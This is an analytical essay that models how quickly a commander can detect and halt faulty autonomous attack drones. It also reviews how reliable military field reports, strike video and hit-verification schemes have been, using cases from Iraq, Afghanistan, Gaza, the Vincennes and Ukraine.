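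At a detection probability of 0.1, moving from daily to hourly reports cuts the number of breaches before a halt by only 31 per cent. Nine breaches in ten go unrecognised, so ten occur on average before anyone recognises one, however often the unit reports. A commander in this position would prevent more breaches by raising the detection probability to 0.5 and keeping daily reports (7.7 breaches) than by moving to hourly reports (10.3).

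### What if breaches are rarer?

No commander will know v in advance. Scharre recalls that before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

Reducing v, the share of attacks that are breaches, reduces the total number of breaches before the halt by a smaller proportion, because rarer breaches take longer to show up. If v falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, with daily reports and d = 0.5, the total falls by about two-thirds, to about 2.5, and the drones fly for about five days before the halt instead of a day and a half. At d = 0.1, the total falls only from 15.0 to 10.5, and the halt takes about three weeks.

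The same arithmetic supports releasing new software in stages. If the unit loads an update on four of its 40 drones and keeps flying the rest on the old software, a fault that turns one attack in ten into a breach produces only 0.02 breaches an hour across the fleet. The commander can then expect 2.5 breaches before the halt instead of 7.7. But waiting five days or more for a result is a serious drawback if the update is meant to counter a new enemy jammer.

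### A cap on the number of attacks

Limiting the number of drones caps the number of attacks without relying on reports. Suppose the unit launches 40 one-use drones and does not replace them. They can make at most 40 attacks, so if one in ten is a breach, the expected number of breaches is at most four, even if nobody supervises the drones. At two attacks an hour, they last about 20 hours, so the last drone is used before the first daily report arrives.

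The cap allows fewer breaches than daily reports do, but more than hourly reports with good detection. It allows fewer than daily reports because there are fewer attacks, while the share of attacks that are breaches is the same. The batch makes 36 attacks that keep to the limits, compared with about 69 before the halt under daily reports at d = 0.5.

If the unit wants to launch more batches, the commander could require a review of each batch before the next one launches. If reviewers examine all 40 attacks and recognise half of the breaches, they have an 87 per cent chance of finding the fault after one batch, and the expected total is about 4.6 breaches. If they recognise only a tenth of them (d = 0.1), the expected total is about 12.1. Both totals are lower than those for daily reports, partly because no drones fly during the review, but the enemy can move freely in that time.

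The CBU-105 bomb, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, also limits harm by carrying a fixed number of small munitions, called skeets. It releases 40 of them, and each can find and attack an armoured vehicle by itself. CNAS notes that the skeets attack within seconds of their release, so supervising them individually would take 40 operators, and it considers a general rule requiring real-time supervision impractical. No report could arrive in time to stop any of the skeets. The harm they can do depends on where a person chooses to drop the bomb, how many skeets it carries, and the area it covers, which is at most about 15 acres.

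Software can also pause a fleet without waiting for a person. Stock exchanges use "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and Scharre wants militaries to build similar fail-safes because no regulator can pause a war. If the 40 drones average two attacks an hour at random, an hour with eight or more attacks will occur only about once every five or six weeks. A rule that pauses the drones at the eighth attack would therefore cause few needless interruptions, and it could stop a sudden burst of attacks. It would not detect a fault that changes what the drones hit without changing how often they attack. The drones must also share a count of their attacks, which jamming can prevent.

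### Checking a sample of attacks

A unit may lack the staff to examine all 48 attacks in a day. Suppose auditors pick ten at random and recognise half of the breaches among them. Each audited attack has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 chance of exposing a breach, so the chance that the audit finds at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If this audit replaces the full daily check, the expected number of breaches before the halt rises from 7.7 to about 14.

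The auditors would need to examine 45 attacks, nearly a full day's total, to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a breach. If they recognised every breach they looked at, 22 would be enough. For small samples, the chance of finding a breach depends mainly on the number of audits multiplied by the detection probability, so ten careful audits can be as likely to find one as twenty hurried audits.

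A clean audit is weak evidence that the drones are keeping to their limits. If one attack in ten is a breach and auditors have an even chance of recognising each breach they examine (d = 0.5), ten audits will find nothing 60 per cent of the time. Even if half of all attacks were breaches, ten audits would find nothing about 6 per cent of the time. If auditors pick the attacks with the clearest video, they will recognise more of the breaches in the sample but may never examine the kinds of attack in which most breaches occur.

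### When a halt does not end the fault

Waymo's robotaxis are a well-documented civilian case of one fault across a fleet. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the American road safety regulator NHTSA, the fault affected the taxis' driving software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's own monitoring identified the event. The company updated the software on 17 November, eight weeks later, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

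On 24 November an official at the regulator asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating when children were travelling to and from school, as the school district in Austin, Texas, had requested after documenting 19 violations (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios reports that Waymo refused to suspend service and said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. In December Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles for the software fix.

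The violations continued, and the district had counted at least 22 by 19 December, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. Waymo told the newspaper that performance had materially improved since the update. Even if that is true, improvement is a weaker result than a halt. In November 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported a new federal investigation into whether the recall had worked.

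One later violation involved a supervisor's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes how a robotaxi in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. The investigators have not yet determined the cause, but changing the car's driving software alone might not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer.

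In the model, a halt is final. If the commander instead has engineers patch the drones and then relaunches them, each failed patch restarts the wait for a halt. Under daily reports at d = 0.5, the expected total rises from 7.7 breaches to 9.6 if each patch has an 80% chance of working, and to 15.4 if the chance is 50%.

Waymo also had unusually good outside observers. According to Education Week (2026), cameras on the school buses recorded the violations, and the district reported them to police. The buses in the drones' square have no such cameras, and the model's detection probabilities are guesses until evidence from field reports can replace them.

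### Where the model misleads

The most dangerous assumption may be that of independent detection. If spoofing has put a false position in a drone's log, every report based on that log will miss the breach for the same reason. Suppose half of all faults are obvious in reports and the other half never appear in them. The average detection probability is then 0.5, and the model predicts 7.7 breaches under daily reports. But an obvious fault would lead to a halt after about seven breaches, while a hidden one would continue until something other than a report ended the operation.

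The rate of breaches can also change with conditions. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably in real conditions. The drones might make no wrong attacks for a month and then hit five tractors on the first morning of the harvest. An average of 0.2 breaches an hour would describe neither period, and hourly reports would do little to limit the harm if all five attacks fell within the same hour.

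A commander who halts the drones quickly will sometimes ground them because of a false alarm. Suppose the drones have no fault, but reports wrongly flag 2 per cent of their attacks as breaches. With 48 attacks a day, he would receive about one false flag a day, and a rule of halting after any flag would ground the drones on 62 per cent of days. If the drones did have the fault and d were 0.1, he would receive about 1.3 flags a day, and he would need weeks to notice the difference. He might reasonably wait for more evidence, and the breaches would continue while he waited.

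Finally, the model counts breaches but does not measure how many people each one kills. Suppose the drones keep to their limits in 999 attacks out of 1,000, and the remaining one hits a crowded shelter and kills 60 people. At 48 attacks a day, that would happen about once every three weeks. News of the strike would spread at once, and the commander might halt the drones within minutes. The model would count this as a single breach, the best possible outcome, while the 7.7 breaches under daily reports might all be strikes on empty lorries. To prevent the strike on the shelter, the commander would have to act before launch, for example by keeping the drones farther from places where people gather or giving them smaller warheads.

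## How far can reports from the field be trusted?

In the 40-drone case, the commander halts the drones only if a breach appears in a report and somebody recognises it. Nobody has published a measurement of how likely that is for autonomous weapons. But investigators have compared what soldiers, aircrews and drone crews reported about other attacks with what happened. They found that the people reporting sometimes did not see the harm, sometimes mistook it for something else, sometimes knew about it and left it out, and sometimes lied.

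A commander needs to know whether a crew could not see what happened or is hiding what it saw, because a better camera helps in the first case but does little in the second.

### Air strikes on the Islamic State

The American-led coalition that began bombing the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in 2014 had few troops near its targets. After a strike, aircrew and analysts looked at the video. If they noticed a possible civilian, or if somebody outside the military alleged harm, staff assessed whether the strike had "more likely than not" harmed civilians. By the coalition's figures in late 2017, 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, had killed civilians.

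Two journalists, Khan and Gopal (2017), tested that figure on the ground for *The Uncounted*. They set out to visit every place hit from the air during Islamic State rule in the centres of two northern Iraqi towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and in a dense neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. This gave them 103 sites. They interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments, compared satellite images from before and after, and mapped the houses and other buildings that the Islamic State had used. They left out damage that Iraqi ground troops had caused in close fighting, and they checked every allegation with local officials, security forces or health workers.

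The Iraqi air force had bombed the same towns, so the investigators had to establish which strikes were the coalition's. American analysts in Qatar compared the coordinates with the coalition's strike log and counted a site as a probable coalition strike if the log listed one within 50 m. Thirty sites qualified, and the strikes on six of them had killed at least 21 civilians. Widening the radius to 600 m raised the total to 65 sites, and the strikes on 15 of them had killed at least 54 civilians. On either count, roughly one strike in five had killed a civilian, about 31 times the official rate.

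The factor of 31 is uncertain. Thirty strikes is a small number, and if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 39 per cent. All thirty were in built-up areas, whereas the official rate covers the whole of Iraq, including targets with no civilians nearby. On the other hand, even 8 per cent would be about 12 times the official rate. Khan and Gopal also left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war.

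The strike log had gaps. The analysts thought it unlikely that the coalition had hit Qaiyara's water-sanitation plant, because the nearest strike in the log was 600 m away. Khan and Gopal then found that the coalition had uploaded a video of a direct hit on the plant. In another case, the coalition had attacked several targets within an hour and logged only one of them. The coalition most often rejected allegations because it had no record of a strike at that time and place, so any gap in the log could lead it to reject a true allegation.

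The case of Basim Razzo shows how long a correction can take to become public after military staff have made it. On 20 September 2015 coalition aircraft destroyed his house and his brother's in Mosul, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted a video the same day and called the houses a car-bomb factory. On 30 October, after a relative wrote about the attack in *The New York Times*, coalition staff found the allegation of civilian deaths credible. But they left the deaths out of the public count, which a spokesman called an administrative oversight. When the journalists asked about the strike in November 2016, a press officer replied that the log had nothing for that date. The coalition confirmed the strike that December, 15 months after the attack.

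### How the military checked allegations

The military's own files explain much of the difference between the two rates. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, reviewed 1,311 of the assessments, which *The New York Times* had obtained through records requests and lawsuits. Investigators visited the strike site in one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. They judged 216 of the allegations credible. More than half of the rejections occurred because staff found either no matching strike in their records or too many possible matches.

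Reporters for the *Times* also went to the sites of 60 strikes that the military accepted had harmed civilians, and about three dozen where it had rejected that claim or not yet assessed it. They found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged in cases where it had relied on its own evidence. Where journalists or charities had already investigated on the ground, the official figures roughly matched theirs.

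At Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, American special forces reported killing 85 fighters at three "staging areas" in July 2016. A military investigation later accepted that 7 to 24 civilians might have died among the fighters. The *Times* collected names and concluded that the staging areas were houses where villagers had gone to shelter, and that more than 120 villagers had died. In Zerai, a neighbourhood of Mosul, a strike in January 2017 killed 16 civilians. Assessors watched 1 minute and 22 seconds of footage from after the strike, saw no civilian casualties, and rejected the allegation that civilians had died. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the *Times*.

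Researchers with official access found similar weaknesses. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) interviewed more than 80 officials, planners, operators and charity workers for *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent study by the research organisation RAND that Congress had ordered. They concluded that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, especially when strikes hit buildings. The military's records were often incomplete, and military officials did not consult outside sources enough before dismissing an allegation. In practice, they also demanded stronger proof than the official "more likely than not" standard.

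Michael McNerney, the lead author, told Army Times (*Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess*, 2022) that staff saved spreadsheets to different shared drives and that even the defence secretary's office had trouble getting data. A remote commander who asked for the total number of breaches by one type of weapon would have needed someone to search the same scattered files.

Outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017, according to an earlier Joint Staff review cited in the study. This is the study's most useful figure for remote supervision, because without charities, journalists and people posting online, the military would have known of fewer than half of the casualties it eventually accepted. It accepted far fewer than outside groups counted.

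### Do outsiders count any better?

The coalition's commanders did not accept that comparison. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had led the coalition, wrote in 2017 that reports of civilian casualties were "vastly inflated" and that critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. The military has drone video, pilots' accounts, strike coordinates and secret intelligence that journalists lack. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, told the *Times* that investigators may be unable to reach a site in hostile territory, and that the enemy hid among civilians and used them as shields.

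Some doubts about reports from the field are justified. Witnesses make mistakes. After an attack on an electrical substation in Mosul in April 2015, a witness said that the third bomb came 15 minutes after the second and did not explode, which did not match the military's imagery. Relatives may describe a dead fighter as a civilian, out of grief or to protect the family. An American consular officer in Baghdad said that people came in every day with invented stories, though the officer believed Razzo. Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target near about half of the deadly strikes in their sample, but a visitor who arrives months later may find no trace of fighters who spent one night in a house. Critics faulted earlier counts of civilian casualties in Iraq for both overcounting and undercounting.

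Assessors who reject a whole account over such mistakes can miss real deaths, because a witness who is wrong about when a bomb fell may still be right that it killed people. In the substation case, assessors dismissed the allegation because of the discrepancies. The military accepted it after the *Times* visited the site and reported at least 18 deaths.

The secret evidence was sometimes weak. Khan and Gopal obtained part of the file on the Razzo houses. An informant had apparently passed on outdated information and confused the houses with a disused military building next door. A drone then filmed the houses for 95 minutes over three days. The analysts saw nothing overtly suspicious, but they treated a man opening a gate as consistent with an Islamic State headquarters. They also noted that no women or children were outdoors, although the drone had filmed mostly in the afternoon heat, in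 a city where women rarely went out.

Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the American air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth required combining the view from the air with conversations with people on the ground, and the record supports him. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, interviewed Khan and Gopal for *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), which notes that three weeks after they published, the coalition had not responded publicly.

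### Seeing a threat that was not there

Mistaking civilians for fighters is harder to count than failing to see them, because people who make that mistake will report the dead as fighters. According to Khan, the military attributed only 4 per cent of the civilian harm cases in its files to misidentification. At the places the *Times* visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents and nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

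An attack in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan shows how a remote observer's misreading can reach the person who decides whether to fire. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew at an air force base in Nevada was following three vehicles. American special forces and Afghan troops were operating near the village of Khod, about seven miles from the convoy, according to the Press Herald. Their commander, who could not see the vehicles himself, suspected that they carried Taliban reinforcements. American helicopters eventually fired on the convoy, which was carrying 30 civilians, and killed up to 23 of them.

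The commander waited several hours before he ordered the attack. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a geographer's reconstruction from the investigation file, describes how an AC-130 gunship ran low on fuel and departed shortly after half past five, leaving the Predator to watch the convoy. The controller who directed aircraft for the troops had stressed that they "really need PID" before anyone dropped a bomb. PID, or positive identification, requires establishing that a target is hostile. The rule was meant to restrain attacks, but that night it also gave everyone on the radio a reason to look for a fact that would permit one.

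Major General Timothy McHale, who led the army's investigation, concluded that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) adds that he called the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional. In a statement published by DVIDS, the US command also blamed command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyse the situation and to give the commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. Additional levels of command had not added scrutiny, because each relied on the description it received.

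The error could not stay hidden for long because the attack also wounded 12 people, including a woman and three children. The command published McHale's findings a little over three months later. Holder (2022) uses the incident in *Compliance Trap* to argue that reducing the number of legal violations is not enough to protect civilians. The crew and the controller were trying to satisfy a rule, and the result was still an attack on three vehicles full of civilians.

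Poor visibility is less of an excuse for the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the city's airport. A strike cell in Qatar, looking for another bomber, followed an aid worker named Zamarai Ahmadi for about eight hours as he drove around the city. A drone then fired a missile at his car in a family compound, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. American officials announced that they had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives.

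*Times* reporters reached the family, traced Ahmadi's day and published a different account on 10 September. The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week later, 19 days after the strike. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, then ordered a further review by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, who was outside the strike planners' chain of command.

Said interviewed 29 people and watched the same video as the strike cell. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication, and found no violation of law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike that killed* (2021). He also found that a child was visible in the compound two minutes before launch. CBS News reports that he concluded nobody had noticed the child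 at the time. Said told reporters that he had weeks to review the footage, while the strike cell had hours.

Said warned against drawing wider lessons from what he called a very unique strike, made under pressure in a dangerous place. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that the case raises basic questions about the methods of the whole drone programme. The files on the war against the Islamic State support that view. In November 2016, special forces attacked a compound in Syria that they believed was an explosives factory. Khan reports that military analysts later found it was probably a cotton gin. White bags were mistaken for ammonium nitrate, reflections from a building for secondary explosions, and a child for a fleeing fighter. Each error made the next easier to believe, and the early reports would have presented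 them all as confirmation.

### Reports written to fit the rules

In those cases, people mostly believed what they reported. But Australian special forces in Afghanistan filed reports that some of their members knew were false, according to an official inquiry.

In March 2016 the head of the Australian army asked the military's inspector-general to look into rumours of serious misconduct in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, led the inquiry, which took more than four years. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Inspector General of the Australian Defence Force*, he heard 423 witnesses and reviewed more than 20,000 documents. The resulting report, IGADF (2020), known as the Brereton report, found credible information that 25 special forces personnel were involved in the alleged unlawful killing of 39 people in 23 incidents. The inquiry was administrative, and "credible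 information" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires.

The official reports of these operations had described the killings as lawful. In Brereton's account, as summarised by the Australian broadcaster SBS, some soldiers placed weapons or equipment on bodies, a practice known as "throwdowns", to make the dead look like legitimate targets. There was also credible information that patrol commanders had made junior soldiers shoot prisoners as their first kill. The patrol then agreed on a cover story for the report, and a code of silence protected that story.

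Legal officers also helped patrols falsify reports. The Strategist, published by an Australian defence think tank, describes raid reports that were sanitised and falsified to conform with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may fire. Legal officers added key words and phrases to make the accounts comply. A headquarters that checked such a report against the rules would have found complete compliance, because the report had been written to match them. Even a careful reader could not detect the falsification without comparing the report with a witness, a body or a photograph that its writers did not control.

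That comparison came late. The findings became public in November 2020, seven to eleven years after the alleged killings, most of which took place in 2012 and 2013 and the rest in 2009 and 2010. Brereton recommended a way for members of the special forces to report outside their own chain of command. The Australian Department of Defence's *Afghanistan Inquiry Reform Plan* has since listed a confidential route for reporting serious incidents among the department's reforms.

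The inquiry has faced accusations of bullying witnesses and of bias. A review that followed a complaint in August 2025 rejected the accusations in all 20 of its findings. Its published summary, IGADF (2026), describes many of the criticisms as anecdotal, unspecific or based on hearsay. The inspector-general's office has not published the full review because it contains evidence from the inquiry, so outsiders cannot check its findings. The review examined how the inquiry treated people and did not rule on the allegations of murder.

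### The ambulances at Rafah

On 23 March 2025, Israeli troops waiting in ambush near Rafah, in southern Gaza, fired on an ambulance and then on the emergency vehicles that followed. They killed 14 emergency workers and a UN employee. The troops crushed the vehicles and buried the bodies, which rescuers recovered about a week later.

Israel at first said that the vehicles did not have their emergency signals on (Michigan Public, 2025). On 5 April the Palestinian Red Crescent released a video from the phone of one of the dead medics, showing ambulances with their headlights on and emergency lights flashing. The military then backtracked on its first account, about two weeks after the shooting.

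The Israeli military's inquiry into the killing of medics in Gaza, published on 20 April, found professional failures, breaches of orders and a failure to report the incident fully. It attributed the first shots to an "operational misunderstanding" in poor visibility. The military dismissed the deputy commander of the reconnaissance unit involved because of his responsibility in the field and "for providing an incomplete and inaccurate report during the debrief", as quoted in BBC News' *'Operational misunderstanding' led to killing of Gaza medics, IDF inquiry says*. The Washington Post's *IDF says 'misunderstanding' led to killings of Gaza emergency workers* reports that, according to the general in charge of the inquiry, this officer fired on a UN vehicle after the unit had realised that it had killed unarmed paramedics.

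It is not publicly known whether the officer lied. The military has not published his debrief, and an incomplete report can come from panic or poor memory as well as from intent. The military denied trying to conceal anything and said the troops had buried the bodies to prevent further harm. The Red Crescent called the inquiry "full of lies" and said it shifted the blame to one officer's personal error. The military also said that six of the dead belonged to Hamas, but DW noted that it provided no evidence.

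On 19 August 2026, nearly 17 months after the shooting, the Israeli military announced a criminal investigation, saying the firing "raises a reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct" (Muller, 2026, *Israeli military to open criminal probes into 2 Gaza attacks*).

Darkness might explain why soldiers mistook the first ambulance, but it is a much weaker explanation for an incomplete debrief, since by then the troops had been among the vehicles and handled the bodies. For a headquarters, an error made at the moment of firing is different from one that remains in the report after the troops have had every chance to correct it.

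### Why reports fail and what exposes them

Overhead video causes much of the error in these reports, even when everyone is honest. The camera cannot see through a roof, a market awning or smoke. After a bombing in Iraq or Syria, rescuers often waited to approach because they feared a second strike on anyone who moved. By the time they carried out the wounded, the recording had often ended, and assessors cited the absence of bodies as evidence that nobody had died. Visiting the site would have corrected many of these errors, but the military almost never did so.

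Units also assessed their own strikes. In one of Khan's cases, a special operations unit dismissed a report of up to nine deaths near Raqqa in a single paragraph, saying it had reviewed its strikes in the area and found no evidence of civilian casualties. An analyst who captured strike imagery told the *Times* that superiors would have the cameras pointed elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target. That is one anonymous account, but it shows how a crew could deliberately turn its camera away and later report truthfully that it observed no civilians.

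Loyalty and fear of punishment both discourage soldiers from reporting incidents. A soldier who reports a comrade may lose the trust of the people he depends on to stay alive. McNerney and colleagues found that investigations carried a stigma of wrongdoing, and that people involved in an incident often never saw the results. Soldiers may therefore never learn whether volunteering an awkward fact helped anyone.

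The errors came to light in different ways, and with very different delays:

| Attack | What exposed the error | Time until the military corrected its account |
|---|---|---|
| Rafah, 2025 | A dead medic's phone | About 2 weeks |
| Kabul, 2021 | Journalists who reached the family | 19 days |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Wounded survivors and a military investigation | About 3 months, for the full findings |
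| Razzo houses, Mosul, 2015 | A survivor, his relatives and journalists | 15 months |
| Zerai, Mosul, 2017 | Journalists | 3 years 8 months |
| Australian raids, 2009–13 | Rumours, then an inquiry | 7 to 11 years |

The corrections were fastest where someone outside the unit had evidence within days. In Kabul, reporters could reach the house almost at once. In Mosul, they had to wait until the Islamic State had lost the area. The Afghan villages had no outside observer whom an Australian headquarters was inclined to believe.

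The table also includes only errors that somebody exposed. If the medic's phone had broken, or Razzo had not had relatives at American universities, the first accounts might still be accepted. A low number of known false reports from a remote area may therefore mean only that nobody was there to contradict them.

### When a launch crew reports a machine's attack

The crew who run the 40 drones also write the daily report, so they are assessing their own work. They may know less about what they hit than a bomber crew does.

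Crews would probably see even less of what their strikes did. A Predator can circle after a strike and film the rubble, but a drone that dives into its target destroys its own camera. If the link failed before the dive, the crew may know only that the drone did not come back. The outside sources behind 58 per cent of the Pentagon's known casualties would also supply far fewer, because few journalists or aid workers can move around a square that armed drones are patrolling. At their most pessimistic, the Iraqi rates suggest that crews' reports would reveal only one breach in 31. The commander could then expect about 36 breaches before a halt under daily reports, compared with 7.7 if reports revealed half of them. The comparison with Iraq is rough, since most civilian deaths there were not breaches of a commander's limit.

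Reports would still misidentify some targets, now by repeating the software's errors. If the software labels a bus as a troop carrier, a crew that did not see it clearly will probably write "troop carrier" in the report. The commander may then take the report as independent confirmation of the mistake that caused the attack. Strikes outside the square remain easier to report correctly, as long as nobody has spoofed the drone's navigation.

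Crews would still have motives to leave things out of their reports, though the motives would be different. A crew may be more willing to admit that the machine hit a tractor, because no comrade pulled the trigger. But the crew chose the settings and may have forgotten to update the list of protected sites. They may also depend on the drones to keep enemy vehicles away from their own trenches, and an honest report could ground all 40 drones. A crew in that position has a strong reason to describe a lorry as military when its status was unclear.

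Lying would take a drone crew less effort than it took the Australian soldiers, who needed a weapon to put beside the body and a patrol willing to keep quiet. A crew 20 km away cannot plant anything, but it may need to change only one word in its report. Fewer people would also know the truth. Brereton could question soldiers who were present at the killings, but after a drone strike there may be nobody from the unit who saw the victims. The drone's log and video might fill part of that gap, if they exist and somebody outside the crew examines them.

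The commander can at least require the crew to say how they know what they report. McNerney and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon give a range of estimates for civilian casualties instead of a single figure, and the crew could similarly state their uncertainty in a daily report on the drones. Suppose a person watched 12 of the day's 48 attacks clearly enough to identify the target, and the crew know the other 36 only from the software's label. The commander could not see that difference in a report of "48 military vehicles destroyed". If the crew recognise half of the breaches among the attacks they watched and none of the rest, the detection probability is 0.125, and the expected number of breaches before a halt is about 13. Reporting the 12 and the 36 separately would not lower that number by itself, but the commander would know that he has no human account of three-quarters of the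 attacks made under his orders.

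## Do video and machine records make reports reliable?

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, over the Persian Gulf. That evening, the crew reported to their task force commander that they had shot down an Iranian F-14 fighter at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's own magnetic tapes that the airliner had climbed steadily since take-off and was at 13,500 feet, flying at about 383 knots, when the first missile hit it (US Department of Defense, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988).

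The tapes were convincing partly because two separate instruments agreed. The ship's radar measured the aircraft's height, and the airliner's transponder, which answers radio queries automatically, gave 12,900 feet three seconds before impact. The crew of a second warship, the *Sides*, also remembered the aircraft climbing, though several people aboard the *Vincennes* remembered it descending. The investigators found that one supervisor had misremembered the timing of a real reading. His figure of 7,800 feet came from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling towards the sea.

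The F-14 identification probably had a similar origin. An operator pointed his query device at the airport as the airliner took off, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The device probably picked up a code from a military aircraft on the ground, and he attached that code to the airliner. The tapes contain only a civilian code for Flight 655, but nobody could confirm where the military signal came from.

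These findings also qualify the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner. The system held data consistent with an airliner, but the crew had to identify the type of aircraft themselves. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do this.

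The ship's consoles showed the aircraft's correct altitude before the captain fired. His air-warfare adviser could have checked it on the display in front of him, but relied on a colleague's increasingly agitated reports. The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, agreed to the attack from his flagship in Bahrain, on condition that the crew warned the aircraft first. He had no usable real-time data link, so he could not check what the crew told him, and he later forwarded their mistaken account.

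A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July, and a navy laboratory in Virginia sent its first results on 8 July. In mid-July, the Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* still described it as unclear whether the airliner had been descending. The defence secretary approved the findings on 19 August, nearly seven weeks after the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Crowe then listed the crew's belief that the airliner was descending as one of their mistakes.

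Even these excellent tapes left gaps. Analysts could not extract data from the ship's display system, so they could not determine what the captain and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles. The tapes also did not show how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive.

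### How Ukraine checks drone strikes

A radar can measure altitude, but to check a drone strike, somebody usually has to look at pictures and decide what the drone hit. Ukraine does this on a larger scale than any other country is known to, through a rewards scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on drones and other equipment in an online government marketplace. The scheme uses Delta, the Ukrainian military's digital map and command system, to record the hits.

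Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). The article describes an entry from April 2026 in which the attack drone's camera films a Russian soldier who sees it too late, throws his hands above his head and begins to run before the video cuts out. A second video shows his body lying in the field. It comes from a surveillance drone, which can record the result because it survives the attack.

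Analysts in Kyiv examine the footage and class each target as "hit" or "destroyed". The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reports that a destroyed tank earns 40 points, a damaged one 20, and a rocket launcher up to 50. Officials change the values to steer units towards preferred targets. The reward for killing a soldier rose from 2 points to 6, and Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* reports that the reward for killing or injuring personnel doubled in September 2025. Doubling 6 gives 12, the figure that Mykhailo Fedorov, who oversaw the scheme, gave for an infantryman that year. The values are now classified.

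*The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports 200,218 confirmed hits in June 2026, up from 105,798 in January. The June figure is about 6,600 a day. If an analyst spends three minutes on each claim, checking that many takes 330 hours a day, or about 41 people working eight-hour shifts. An army at war can staff that, but three minutes is not long to compare two videos and rule out a duplicate.

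Fedorov has said every strike has video confirmation, according to Interfax-Ukraine. But the confirmed total does not show how many claims analysts rejected or how many they wrongly accepted, and neither figure appears to be public. If 1 per cent of June's confirmed hits were wrong, the total would include about 2,000 false entries.

Some evidence suggests that reports are unreliable, but none of it measures how often they are wrong. *Destruction rating*, a Ukrainian article, describes a dispute over December 2024, when one brigade claimed the most destroyed targets and units operating nearby doubted the verification. A soldier told the BBC that units spend too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attack vehicles that are already disabled. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* rebuts a Russian story that units were buying fake strike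 videos. The website that supposedly sold them could not be found, so the story is no evidence of fraud. The verifiers are also close to the scheme, since Brave1, the government agency behind the marketplace, took on verifying hits and assigning points, according to UNITED24 Media.

### What a record of hits leaves out

Points give a unit good reasons to film its attacks, keep a second drone overhead and upload the results promptly. A commander will probably get a better count of the tanks his drones destroyed from this scheme than from written reports. But the ministry counts only Russian personnel, vehicles, weapons, shelters and drones, so a strike on a civilian bus would not be counted.

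Suppose a unit makes 48 attacks in a day, of which 40 hit military vehicles, five hit civilian vehicles, and three miss. The unit uploads records of only the 40 successes, and the analysts correctly confirm all of them. The commander has an accurate record of hits that contains none of the five breaches. The analysts have no reason to look for breaches, because their job is to catch units that overstate their hits.

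Video can also contain evidence of a breach that nobody is looking for. A reviewer checking the April footage for points needs to know whether the soldier was killed or badly wounded, but one checking it against the law of war would also ask whether he was surrendering when he raised his hands. The Post's description leaves that unclear, because he then ran.

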